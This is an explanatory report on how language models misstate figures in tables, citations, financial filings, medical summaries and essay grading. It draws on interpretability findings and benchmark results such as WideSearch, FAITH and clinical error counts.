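The sum of two whole numbers below 100 has 199 possible values, and 20 of these end in 5. The size path narrows those 20 to one. As a simplification, suppose the model picks the number with the chosen last digit that is closest to its size estimate. The first row of the table is the sum that Lindsey and colleagues traced, and the other two rows show what would happen if one path failed.

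| | Size estimate | Last digit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both paths work | Near 92 | 5 | 95 |
| Size path fails | Near 84 | 5 | 85 |
| Last-digit path fails | Near 92 | 4 | 94 |

Both wrong answers look reasonable. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, and 94 is only about 1% too low. The size path would have to fail much more badly to produce a nonsensical answer such as 12 or 4,000.

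When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described carrying the 1. A model's explanation of a figure is therefore weak evidence of how it got it. Newer models can avoid many such slips by writing out a calculation or running code, but they don't necessarily do so for every cell of a table.

### The same features in spreadsheets and citations

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts without a plus sign. One such text is a table of astronomical observations that each lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The latest observation began at minute 6, and the feature helps the model predict that it ended at minute 45.

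Another example is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The model has features for when the journal was founded, and it in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Because 1998 is a believable year in the right decade, only someone who knows the journal or looks it up would notice the error.

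A model can therefore work out a year from a volume number without knowing anything about the article. GPT-4.1's reference for "Generative adversarial networks" gives the wrong volume, 66, and the wrong year, 2023, which fit the same arithmetic. *Communications of the ACM* reached volume 63 in 2020, so adding 1957 to the volume number gives the year. Nobody has traced whether GPT-4.1 calculated it this way.

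The feature is also active in a business table, where it helps predict a monthly cost. The first four columns below come from that table, which is in an open dataset. The last column is added for comparison, because the cost is exactly 30% of revenue in the early months.

| Month | Revenue | Cost | Net revenue | 30% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $29,900 | $8,970 | $20,930 | $8,970 |
| 3 | $59,800 | $17,940 | $41,860 | $17,940 |
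| 4 | $89,700 | $26,880 | $62,820 | $26,910 |
| 5 | $119,600 | $35,820 | (cut off) | $35,880 |

If the cost was meant to stay at 30%, the figures for months 4 and 5 are slightly wrong. Lindsey and colleagues describe the column as rising by $8,970 from $26,880, but that would give $35,850. All three candidates for month 5 start with 35, the sum of 26 and roughly 9, and differ only in the last three digits, where a reader is least likely to notice a mistake. Month 4 also passes a common check, since $89,700 minus $26,880 is $62,820. An error in one cell can carry over into the next and leave the row consistent.

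### What a column tells the model

Suppose a table gives a company's operating margin as 11.8% in 2021, 12.4% in 2022 and 12.9% in 2023, and a model has to fill in the figure for 2024. The column provides four kinds of information about the missing figure.

| Clue | What it suggests for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Unit | A percentage |
| Decimal places | One |
| Range | Somewhere near 12% |
| Trend | Slightly above 12.9% |

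There are about 1,000 percentages with one decimal place between 0 and 100, so identifying one takes about 10 bits of information if all are equally likely. If the column narrows the choice to the 20 values from 12.5% to 14.4%, the remaining 4.3 bits have to come from the company's accounts. A model using only the column would always give a plausible figure, but it would be right only about one time in 20.

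Now suppose the company lost its largest customer and its true margin for 2024 was 9.7%. A guess of 13.4% fits the column better than the true figure, and a reader looking for odd values would question the 9.7%. Guesses based on a trend are least accurate when something has changed, and that change is often what the reader wants the table to show.

A model might follow such a pattern even when the prompt contains the right value. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between the answer the prompt supports and an answer common in training text. In one of their examples, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which is the usual advice for short distances, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

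On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. Hu and colleagues also prove that the more common of two associations prevails, but their proof assumes that the details of the prompt don't change the balance between them, which comes close to assuming the result. They didn't test tables, so the car wash example shows only that a familiar pattern can override a stated fact.

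### Basketball reports in 2017 and 2025

Researchers ran into this problem years before ChatGPT, in data-to-text generation, where a program turns a table into prose. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, trained neural networks to write basketball reports from box scores, the tables of statistics for each game. They used about 4,900 professionally written reports, each paired with a box score of around 628 entries.

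To check the results, they trained a second program to extract facts such as "Miami Heat, 95, points" from a report, and looked for each one in the box score. They also calculated BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a text's wording matches a human version. For comparison, they wrote a simple template with blanks for each player's name and statistics.

| Writer | Extracted facts found in the box score | BLEU |
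|---|---|---|
| Template | 99% | 6.9 |
| Weakest neural system | 47% | 10.2 |
| Most accurate neural system | 71% | 14.5 |
| Human journalists | 92% | 100 (by definition) |

The neural systems wrote more like journalists, but the template was far more accurate. The template's software copies each value from a fixed cell, so it can't put a rebound count where the points belong. The networks learned to predict the next word of a report, and the box score was only one thing that helped.

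In one generated report, the Utah Jazz beat the Houston Rockets 117–91. The report uses typical sports-page phrases, such as "19 percent from deep", but it gives both teams the same win–loss record and says the Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets 49–49. It also names James Harden, a Rockets player, as one of the Jazz's leaders.

People make this kind of mistake too. In the paper's example box score, the Heat's row contains the 103 points and 49% shooting that the accompanying article gives to the Hawks. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) also reports a bug in how the dataset was created, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

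Language models have improved a lot since then, but a recent hand count still found 3,312 errors in 180 summaries of basketball games. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) had two open models from 2024 summarize 30 games from play-by-play records, which list every shot, foul and rebound. They gave each model each game in three formats.

| Format of the records | Llama 3.1 70B, errors per 100 words | Qwen2.5 72B, errors per 100 words |
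|---|---|---|
| JSON | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Table with one row per event | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Plain descriptions | 7.1 | 6.0 |

Even with JSON, a typical summary had about ten errors, including wrong numbers, wrong names and subjective phrases such as "pivotal moment". The counts can't be compared directly with the 2017 percentages because the input and scoring method were different.

JSON worked best even though it was the longest format, at 70,000 to 80,000 tokens per game compared with 13,000 for the plain descriptions. In JSON, each field's name is next to its value, while in a table with more than 450 rows, the column heading may be thousands of tokens away. This would explain the ranking of the three formats, though the study didn't test it separately.

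### Getting a whole table right

Accuracy per cell is a poor guide to how often a whole table is correct. By the same compounding formula used for citations, a table with 80 cells that are each right 98% of the time would have no errors only about 20% of the time.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of both individual cells and whole tables. Its benchmark has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that a model with web search must answer with a complete table. One question asks for the date, name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025, which requires a table of 533 rows. The score for cells, called item F1, combines the share of the model's cells that are correct with the share of the required cells that it supplied. A table counts as correct only if it has no wrong, missing or extra cells.

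In 2025, OpenAI's o3, working as a team of agents, got the most tables right of any system, at 5.1%, with a cell score of 57.3%. The conference version of *WideSearch* (2026) gives the best result as 7%. Ten people who each worked alone on two questions, using any tools they liked, got 20% of the tables right.

Models have since reached about the same level. The table compares the 2025 results with August 2026 figures from *WideSearch* (2026), a results page from OpenRouter, which provides access to many models.

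| Who filled in the tables | Cell score | Whole tables correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, team of agents (2025) | 57.3% | 5.1% |
| One person (2025) | 82.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 84.0% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 83.4% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) | 77.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 68.2% | 20.2% |

The 2026 models had only excerpts from search results, so they would probably do better with full pages. Another system, in *SearchOS-V1* (2026), scored 80.3% on individual cells but only 56.5% when a whole row had to be correct.

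The errors must be concentrated in some tables. Nearly every table in the benchmark has more than 100 cells, so if errors were independent, a model with 84% of its cells right would almost never get a whole table right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 21 out of 100 tables entirely right, so its average cell score on the other 79 was about 80%. Claude Opus 5 got almost as many tables entirely right with a much lower cell score, so it must have done worse on the rest. Some of its tables may have scored zero because the scoring program couldn't read them.

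OpenRouter describes an attempt in which a model had to list abortion clinics near Fresno, California, with their Saturday hours in 2024. The model found three of the six clinics and gave the first two the same hours, 8:00 am to 4:30 pm, but only the first was open on Saturdays. The second clinic's hours are in the right format and match the cell above. The model may have filled them in from the pattern of the column or misread a search result.

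*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) ran a similar test with 228 tables on Korean subjects and scored finding the right rows separately from filling them in. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8% on finding the rows, 74.3% on the cells in them and 53.7% on complete rows, and got 19.3% of the tables entirely right. Claude Opus 4.7 found essentially the right rows but had at least one wrong cell in 66% of the tables.

Strict scoring explains little of this. The scoring program treated "12,742 km" and "12742" as the same value. Using a language model to also accept differently worded answers raised the scores for complete rows by at most 4.9 percentage points. Jeong concludes that finding the right value is harder than formatting it.

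Tables with more columns were harder, since every extra column adds another value to each row that the model can get wrong. GPT-5.5's score for complete rows fell from 58.9% on the easiest tables, which typically had three columns, to 48.1% on the hardest, which typically had seven. Tables with more rows were not noticeably harder.

More searching helped when OpenRouter varied the search limit for a single model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 13% of the tables with one round of searching and 21% with up to 25. With a different search engine, the gain was smaller, from 13% to 16%. Jeong also argues that more searching doesn't help, because the models that searched most had some of the lowest scores, but those models were weaker to begin with.

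### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models let us test the popular explanation that models invent facts because they write from left to right and can't go back. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes, in any order, using the words on both sides of each blank.

*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) compares diffusion models with ordinary ones. Each model described a few selected cells of a table in one sentence. The researchers checked 30 sentences from each of four models by hand.

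| Model | Type | Parameters | Faithful to the table | Wrong person or thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Left to right | 117 million | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-Neo | Left to right | 1.3 billion | 0% | 14% |
| LLaDA | Diffusion | 8 billion | 47% | 23% |
| LLaDA, fine-tuned on the task | Diffusion | 8 billion | 27% | 40% |

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo often went off topic, while LLaDA usually stayed on topic but got one detail wrong. Given only the year 2016, the title *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn, LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams starred as Evelyn. Alma Jodorowsky played the role, but the input didn't include her name, so a sentence faithful to the input would not have named an actress.

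Worked examples made LLaDA's sentences more like the human ones but less faithful to the table. With five examples in the prompt instead of none, its BLEU score rose from 11.3 to 22.0, while an automatic estimate of how well the table supported each sentence fell from 0.78 to 0.52. The human description of *Kids in Love* names the actress even though the selected cells don't. If the examples also included names missing from their cells, they would have taught the model to include a name whether or not the cells gave one.

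LLaDA's errors show that writing from left to right can't be the only cause of wrong details. The comparison doesn't show which type of model is more accurate, because LLaDA is much larger and newer than GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. A smaller diffusion model in the study, MDLM, scored no better than GPT-Neo on the automatic estimate when neither was given examples. Merimi and colleagues warn against generalizing their results to either type, and *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports that diffusion models have their own failure modes.

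LLaDA's settings leave part of the popular explanation untested. The model had 64 passes to fill 64 positions, so it still fixed about one token per pass, starting with its highest-confidence predictions. An early wrong choice could therefore still affect later ones.

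## How often do financial and medical summaries misstate their sources?

In one large test, leading models from 2025 got 4–11% of figures wrong when extracting them from company annual reports. In another, an AI system reading 5,000 such reports made errors on 9–18% of figures, depending on the file format. Physicians who checked model-written hospital records found two to three errors in each, about one more than in records written by other physicians. Most of the financial errors were real figures that the model had misread, and most of the medical ones were omissions.

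A model can misstate a source by reading the wrong row or period, getting the unit or scale wrong, miscalculating, or following a learned expectation instead of the text. Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, because the right value is in the source.

### From a source line to a misstatement

One of Bank of America's quarterly reports contains the line "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145". The amounts are in millions of dollars, and brackets mark negative numbers. Such reports usually give the latest quarter first, then the same quarter a year earlier, then the year-to-date figures for both years.

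Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for the net change in the nine months ended September 30, 2025. The correct figure is 3,145, but the model answered −2,874. If the columns follow the usual order, that is the figure for the same period in 2026. The table shows this and other errors a model could make with the same line.

| What goes wrong | Resulting answer |
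|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,145 million |
| Wrong period (the model's actual error) | −$2,874 million |
| Wrong row | The amount for a different item |
| Wrong scale | $3,145 |
| Failed calculation | A change of $271 million between the two years, instead of a fall of $6,019 million, because the model ignored the brackets |
| Learned expectation | An amount the model remembers from an earlier report |

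The model also gave the page number and quoted the line word for word. Someone who looked up the quotation would find 2,874 in it, and would notice the error only by also reading the column headings.

### Misread figures and invented ones

Nandula put 1,000 questions like this one to ten open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. The questions covered recent filings by 45 large US companies, and each came with three pages. The models had to give the figure, the page and a supporting quotation, and a program checked whether the quotation was genuine and contained the figure.

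The pages contained the answer to 875 of the questions. Across the ten models, 10.8% of responses to these questions gave a wrong value and still passed every check. Of these wrong values, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were for the wrong item. The 57% is slightly inflated because 30 of the questions came with a page that didn't state the scale. Without them, it falls to 54%.

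The other 125 questions had no answer in the pages. The models usually identified these correctly, but 5.8% of the time they gave some other figure from the page, along with a genuine quotation.

Accuracy depended heavily on where the figure was. The models averaged 79% on current figures in the main financial statements, 46% on figures for individual business segments, and 41% on numbers in prose. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 83% of all answerable questions right.

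Nandula's breakdown can't show how often models invent figures, since an invented figure would normally fail the check. *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026) describes a larger study that gives a better idea. Four accounting and finance researchers used AI to extract figures from 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. When the AI had the filing to work from, it invented fewer than 2% of the figures. Far more often, it picked the wrong figure, confused one item with another or misread the scale.

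The total error rate was 18.2% when the filing was plain text, 15.8% when it was a web page, and 9.2% when it was in XBRL, a format that labels each figure for computers. Text and web filings may list amounts in thousands or millions, with the unit noted elsewhere in the table, whereas XBRL gives every amount in full. XBRL almost eliminated scale errors, which suggests that models often fail to connect a figure with a distant note.

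Figures in the notes to the accounts were harder to retrieve than those in the main statements. For the main statements, XBRL US (2025), which promotes the XBRL format, reports error rates of 17.0% for plain text and 14.7% for web pages. Errors were also more common for larger and more complex companies. A newer version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, especially with web pages, when the researchers repeated the analysis.

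*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) classifies 20,682 failures by twenty models. Invented information was also the least common kind of failure here, at 9%, compared with 49% for missing or incomplete information and 45% for misunderstandings. Some failures fell into two categories. Hallucination rates varied widely between models, from 0.08% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.0% for Mistral 3.

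### Recovering hidden figures from annual reports

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could restore missing figures in annual reports. The researchers took sentences from the section in which managers discuss the year's results and masked one figure at a time. They gave the model the tables from that section, the sentences on either side, and a hint about whether the answer was a percentage or an amount. The main dataset has 2,406 figures from 453 S&P 500 companies, with an average of 19 tables per company.

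The figures fall into four types:

- **Direct lookup:** the figure is in a single table cell.
- **Comparative calculation:** the model has to compare one item across periods or categories, for example to find the growth in revenue.
- **Bivariate calculation:** the model has to combine two items, for example to find a profit margin.
- **Multivariate calculation:** the model has to combine three or more items or work through several steps.

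An answer counted as correct if both the number and the unit, such as dollars, matched the original. The program allowed for rounding and for different ways of writing the same amount. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the second column also counts answers with the right number but a missing or wrong unit.

| Model | All figures | Number only | Lookup (1,606 figures) | Comparative (635) | Bivariate (135) | Multivariate (10) |
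|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 97.8 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.2 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 80.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 40.9 | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 |

At least one of Claude's scores must be wrong, because its results on the four types imply an overall accuracy of about 92%, not 95.6%. The other rows are consistent.

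Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as reasoning becomes more complex, and that even the best models make errors on 10–20% of multi-step calculations. But that range comes from only ten figures, of which Gemini missed one and Claude missed two. A smaller dataset, which financial experts labelled by hand, has eight more such figures. Gemini missed two, while Claude and GPT-4.1 missed five each. Over all 18, Gemini was right on 15, Claude on 11 and GPT-4.1 on 6, so the error rate for most leading models of 2025 could be well above 20%.

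The main dataset may also be easier than real work, because the researchers kept a figure only if Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 all judged that a model could work it out from the text supplied. This removed figures on which the three models disagreed, which were probably among the hardest.

Gemini and Llama both did better on bivariate calculations than on lookups, so accuracy doesn't fall steadily across the simpler types. Gemini's number was right 97.8% of the time, and nearly three-quarters of its errors were only in the unit, such as a missing dollar sign. Llama made many scale errors, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting the scale errors alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

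A model can also do correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers. In one report, an investment fund bought 90% of a venture, which then bought a shopping centre, Mohawk Commons, for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had to fill in a hidden figure, the $20.2 million price of the fund's stake. Both took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million, leaving out the mortgage that paid for most of the building.

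Gemini found the mortgage in a table, which gave the company's 18.1% share as $7.2 million. It calculated a total debt of $39.7 million, subtracted this from the purchase price, and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million to get $20.2 million. The exact match was partly due to a rounding error, because dividing 7.2 by 0.181 gives 39.8, which would have led to $20.1 million.

Newer models still make these kinds of errors, though the available results are mostly individual cases. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) describes a model that gave a company's 2025 revenue as $2,949 million, while the annual report lists $2,977 million. The wrong figure is only about 1% too low and appears nowhere in the relevant part of the report. Another model entered "N/A" for values the source clearly stated.

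In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, an agent running on GPT-5.4 gave a company's revenue as $189.5 billion in one table and $201.0 billion in another. The tables labeled the periods slightly differently, but the test required the two figures to match. The AI company Mercor (2026) tested models on 25 financial calculations based on real documents with charts and images. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly misread values in the images and sometimes applied the wrong calculation to the right values.

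### When a learned expectation overrides the text

Training on financial text can make a model more likely to put familiar amounts into a summary, even when they aren't in the source. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. They left the first unchanged, fine-tuned the second on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and fine-tuned the third on those examples plus 2,500 more that taught financial concepts and calculations.

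Each version summarized 240 short financial texts. A program flagged any amount with a currency sign or code that it couldn't find in the source. It flagged 5.4% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% of the second version's and 90.8% of the third's. (The paper's abstract gives 98% for the third, but its tables give 90.8%.)

The program sometimes flagged amounts that the original model had copied correctly from real filings. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the 120 texts that contained no amounts, because any amount in their summaries had to be invented. The original model invented an amount in 0.8% of these summaries, the second version in 96.7% and the third in 90.0%.

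The fine-tuned models kept inserting the same amounts, whatever the text was about. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the second version's summaries and "USD 1011 million" in half of the third's. Neither amount appeared in any summary by the original model. One summary replaced the source's growth rate of 142% with rates of 11–14%.

Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. In a separate test, a version trained only on calculations got within 1% of the right answer on 32% of problems, compared with none for the original model. Yet adding calculation examples to the financial writing made the model invent amounts more often. The third version also had more training examples than the second, so the researchers trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, partly because it sometimes repeated one sentence until it ran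 out of space.

The study tested one small model, and the examples of financial writing used to train it were synthetic. If many of them followed the same pattern, the model may have learned it more strongly than it would have from varied, real reports. The study shows that fine-tuning can cause this failure, but gives little evidence of how common it is in commercial financial models.

In other tests, models mostly followed the text they received. The study by Hu and colleagues includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both candidates, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. When given only the two names, models from four companies chose wrongly 2.5–37.2% of the time. When the prompt also included both scientists' profiles, error rates fell to 0–3.4%, and there were no errors in six of the eight model settings.

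The models did worse on the everyday problems, even though those prompts also contained everything they needed. The profiles state the deciding fact directly, but the everyday problems require the model to work out what a stated fact implies. A model's expectations are probably more likely to override a source that only implies the answer, which may be why they affect copying a figure less than explaining one.

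*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarizes experiments in which researchers gave models text that contradicted what they had learned. The models were least likely to accept the text when the fact was the kind that changes over time. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted acceptance better than how well known it was. The same may apply to a company's revenue or a patient's dose, which also change over time, but the experiments used general-knowledge questions, not accounts or medical records.

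### Errors that clinicians counted

Medical summaries are harder to score than financial tables because a good summary leaves out most of the record. In studies, clinicians therefore compare each summary with its source and decide which errors matter.

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo summarized 100 stays at a San Francisco hospital from the clinical notes. Physicians checked its summaries and the original physician-written ones against the notes, without knowing who wrote each one. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* reports a similar count for newer models, which wrote the first senior ward-round record for patients with acute poisoning. The table shows the average number of errors per document.

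| Type of error | Discharge: GPT-4 Turbo | Discharge: physicians | Ward round: GPT-5.1 | Ward round: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ward round: physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Omitted | 1.75 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Invented | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

In both studies, the models left out about twice as much as the physicians did but didn't invent significantly more or less. Some of the physicians' "inventions" may be true, because a physician may remember something about a patient that nobody wrote down.

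Few of the errors in the discharge summaries seemed dangerous. Of about 290 errors in the GPT-4 Turbo summaries, reviewers judged that six could cause permanent harm or worse, compared with five of about 180 in the physicians' summaries. Five of the model's six were omissions. On a scale from 0 to 7, the potential for harm of a whole summary averaged 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for the physicians.

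The largest count of these errors is in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Fifty doctors checked 450 notes a model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors | Errors per note | Major errors per note |
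|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, in the notes | 12,999 | 191 (1.47%) | 84 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Omitted, from the transcripts | 49,590 | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

Inventions appeared in 1.47% of sentences, and there was about one major invention for every five notes. Inventions were more likely than omissions to be major (44% compared with 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for most of the major errors. Almost a third of the inventions were negations, which the researchers list separately from plain fabrications.

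These rates are averages over 18 versions of the prompt and software, all tested on the same 25 consultations. One version's 25 notes contained one major fabrication, while another's contained 25. The averages therefore describe the series of experiments better than they describe any finished product.

The number of omissions found also depends on how hard someone looks for them. *OmitEHR* (2026) used software to search the records behind 25 model-written hospital summaries and list ten possible omissions for each. Two clinicians reviewed the lists. On average, at least one of them considered 5.6 of the ten clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 2.8. Clinicians evidently differ a lot on what a summary should include, so omission rates are hard to compare across studies.

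Studies that ask for an overall judgement tend to be more favourable to models. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians rate 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital without knowing which GPT-4o had written. The model's summaries scored about the same as the physicians' for correctness and lower for completeness. Both reviewers would have trusted 85.3% of the model's summaries for routine use and rejected 3.1%, while both would have trusted 95.5% of the physicians'.

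In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital admissions to meet a quality standard. On average, they changed 31.5% of a model-written summary and 44.8% of a physician-written one. Edits for style or length aren't errors, so a model's summary can need less editing than a physician's and still leave out more facts.

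### Wrong doses and wrong reasons

The counts above sort errors into inventions, omissions and inaccuracies, or similar groups, so they don't show how many involved a dose, a date or a laboratory value. Individual cases suggest that models can leave out these details as well as change them.

*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* gives the example of a patient leaving hospital with several changes to their medication. The physician's instructions lowered the dose of amlodipine, stopped hydrochlorothiazide, replaced atenolol with metoprolol, and added two drugs against blood clots. One model's version mentioned no medication. Another included metoprolol and the clotting drugs, but not the instruction to stop taking atenolol. Everything in that excerpt was correct, yet a patient who followed it could take both atenolol and metoprolol, which lower the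 heart rate in the same way.

Other errors are in the prose. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which uses simulated patient records, describes a patient whose doctor raised the dose of the diabetes drug metformin. According to the record, the doctor did this because the patient had tolerated the starting dose of 500 mg. The AI's summary attributed the increase to "worsening control", although the patient hadn't yet had the repeat blood test that would show this.

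Poor blood sugar control is a common reason for raising the dose of a diabetes drug, so the model may have given that expected reason instead of the recorded one. A reader who checked the dose against the medication list would find it correct, and would have to read the consultation notes to discover that the reason was wrong. Reviewers found 11 inaccuracies of various kinds in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.

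Errors may be especially common when a model has to explain as well as summarize. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* examines 20 psychiatric notes that a model had rewritten for patients and reports 134 errors, or 6.7 per note. Speculation made up 41% of the errors, the largest group, and appeared in 19 of the 20 notes. Other errors included misunderstood psychiatric terms, statements attributed to the wrong person and added emotional language.

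Some numbers in a medical record are judgements that the model has to make itself. In the study of poisoning patients, DeepSeek-V3.2's typical errors included rating cases one point too high on the Poisoning Severity Score, which doctors use to grade how ill a patient is. The reviewers described this error as systematic, so the model was probably applying the scale too severely rather than misreading individual records.

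## How reliable are the grades that models give?

Some leading models now mark exams much as experts do, and models usually give nearly the same mark when given the same work again. On school essays, though, many models give too many middling scores, and two models' scores for the same essays can differ by an average of a fifth of the scale. The written reasons a model gives for a mark don't always explain it.

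Unlike a citation, a grade often has no single correct value. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer from the Thai bar exam that reached the right conclusions but never cited the section of law behind one exception. One official examiner gave it 1 mark, while two others gave it 7 and 8. The exam's regulation doesn't settle who was right. Researchers therefore measure how well a model's grades agree with experts' grades, and with the model's own when it grades the same work again.

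### Measuring agreement

The usual statistic for essay scores is quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the gaps between two markers' scores with the gaps that would remain if someone shuffled one marker's scores at random among the essays:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(a_n-b_n)^2}{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(a_m-b_n)^2}$$

Here $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the two markers' scores for essay $n$, and $N$ is the number of essays. The top of the fraction is the average squared gap between the two scores for the same essay. The bottom is the average squared gap over every pairing of one marker's scores with the other's, which is the average result of shuffling the scores among essays. A gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) cites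 0.70 as the minimum for using automated essay scores in practice.

Suppose an expert gives six essays the scores 1 to 6, and two other markers score the same essays.

| Marker | Scores for the six essays | Average error | Correlation with expert | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | | | |
| Spread-out marker | 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Bunched marker | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

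The bunched marker never puts a weaker essay above a stronger one, and it matches the expert exactly on two essays, while the spread-out marker never matches exactly. But the bunched marker gives the worst essay a 3 and the best a 4. Its average squared gap from the expert is 1.67, compared with 3.17 after shuffling, so its kappa is 1 − 1.67/3.17, or 0.47. Correlation doesn't reflect this narrow range because it doesn't depend on how much of the scale a marker uses.

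Similar average grades can also hide disagreement about individual answers. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), people rated the consistency of explanations at 3.90 out of 4 on average, and a model rated it at 3.81. But agreement between the model and the people, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.30, compared with 0.85 between two human experts.

### How closely models match human markers

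Three studies from 2026 are large enough to compare in some detail. Rangel and Davalos had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli had 12 models score 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval used two models to mark 1,752 handwritten scripts from a Belgian maths entrance exam.

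| | Rangel and Davalos | Sunkavalli | Schaus and Ronval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human markers | Kappa 0.27–0.60 | Correlation 0.47–0.56 (Portuguese); 0.51–0.69 for the best models (English) | Correlation 0.92–0.97 (Gemini 3.8 Flash); 0.77–0.93 (GLM-5.3-Flash) |
| Agreement between human markers | Kappa 0.745 | Correlation 0.62–0.77 (English only) | Not measured |
| Spread of the model's scores | 0.62 times the human spread (median model) | Bunched on two of four English essay sets | 0.98–1.06 times the human spread (Gemini) |
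| Change on re-marking | Not tested | Small for most models | 0.58 points out of 40 on average (Gemini, geometry) |

The maths results are much better, perhaps because a derivation is easier to call right or wrong than an argument. Schaus and Ronval found that human error caused some of the remaining disagreement, since graders had sometimes clicked the wrong box and given full marks to a blank answer. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, found a similar correlation, 0.97, between Claude Opus 4.6's marks and the course teacher's on 20 handwritten computer graphics exams. The model's marks were higher by 0.68 out of 20, and it repeatedly gave credit for answers that used the right keywords without showing understanding.

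The strongest commercial models may already match people at grading essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a kappa of 0.748 on the first 50 of Rangel and Davalos' essays, almost exactly the human figure. But with so few essays, its true kappa could be between about 0.59 and 0.85.

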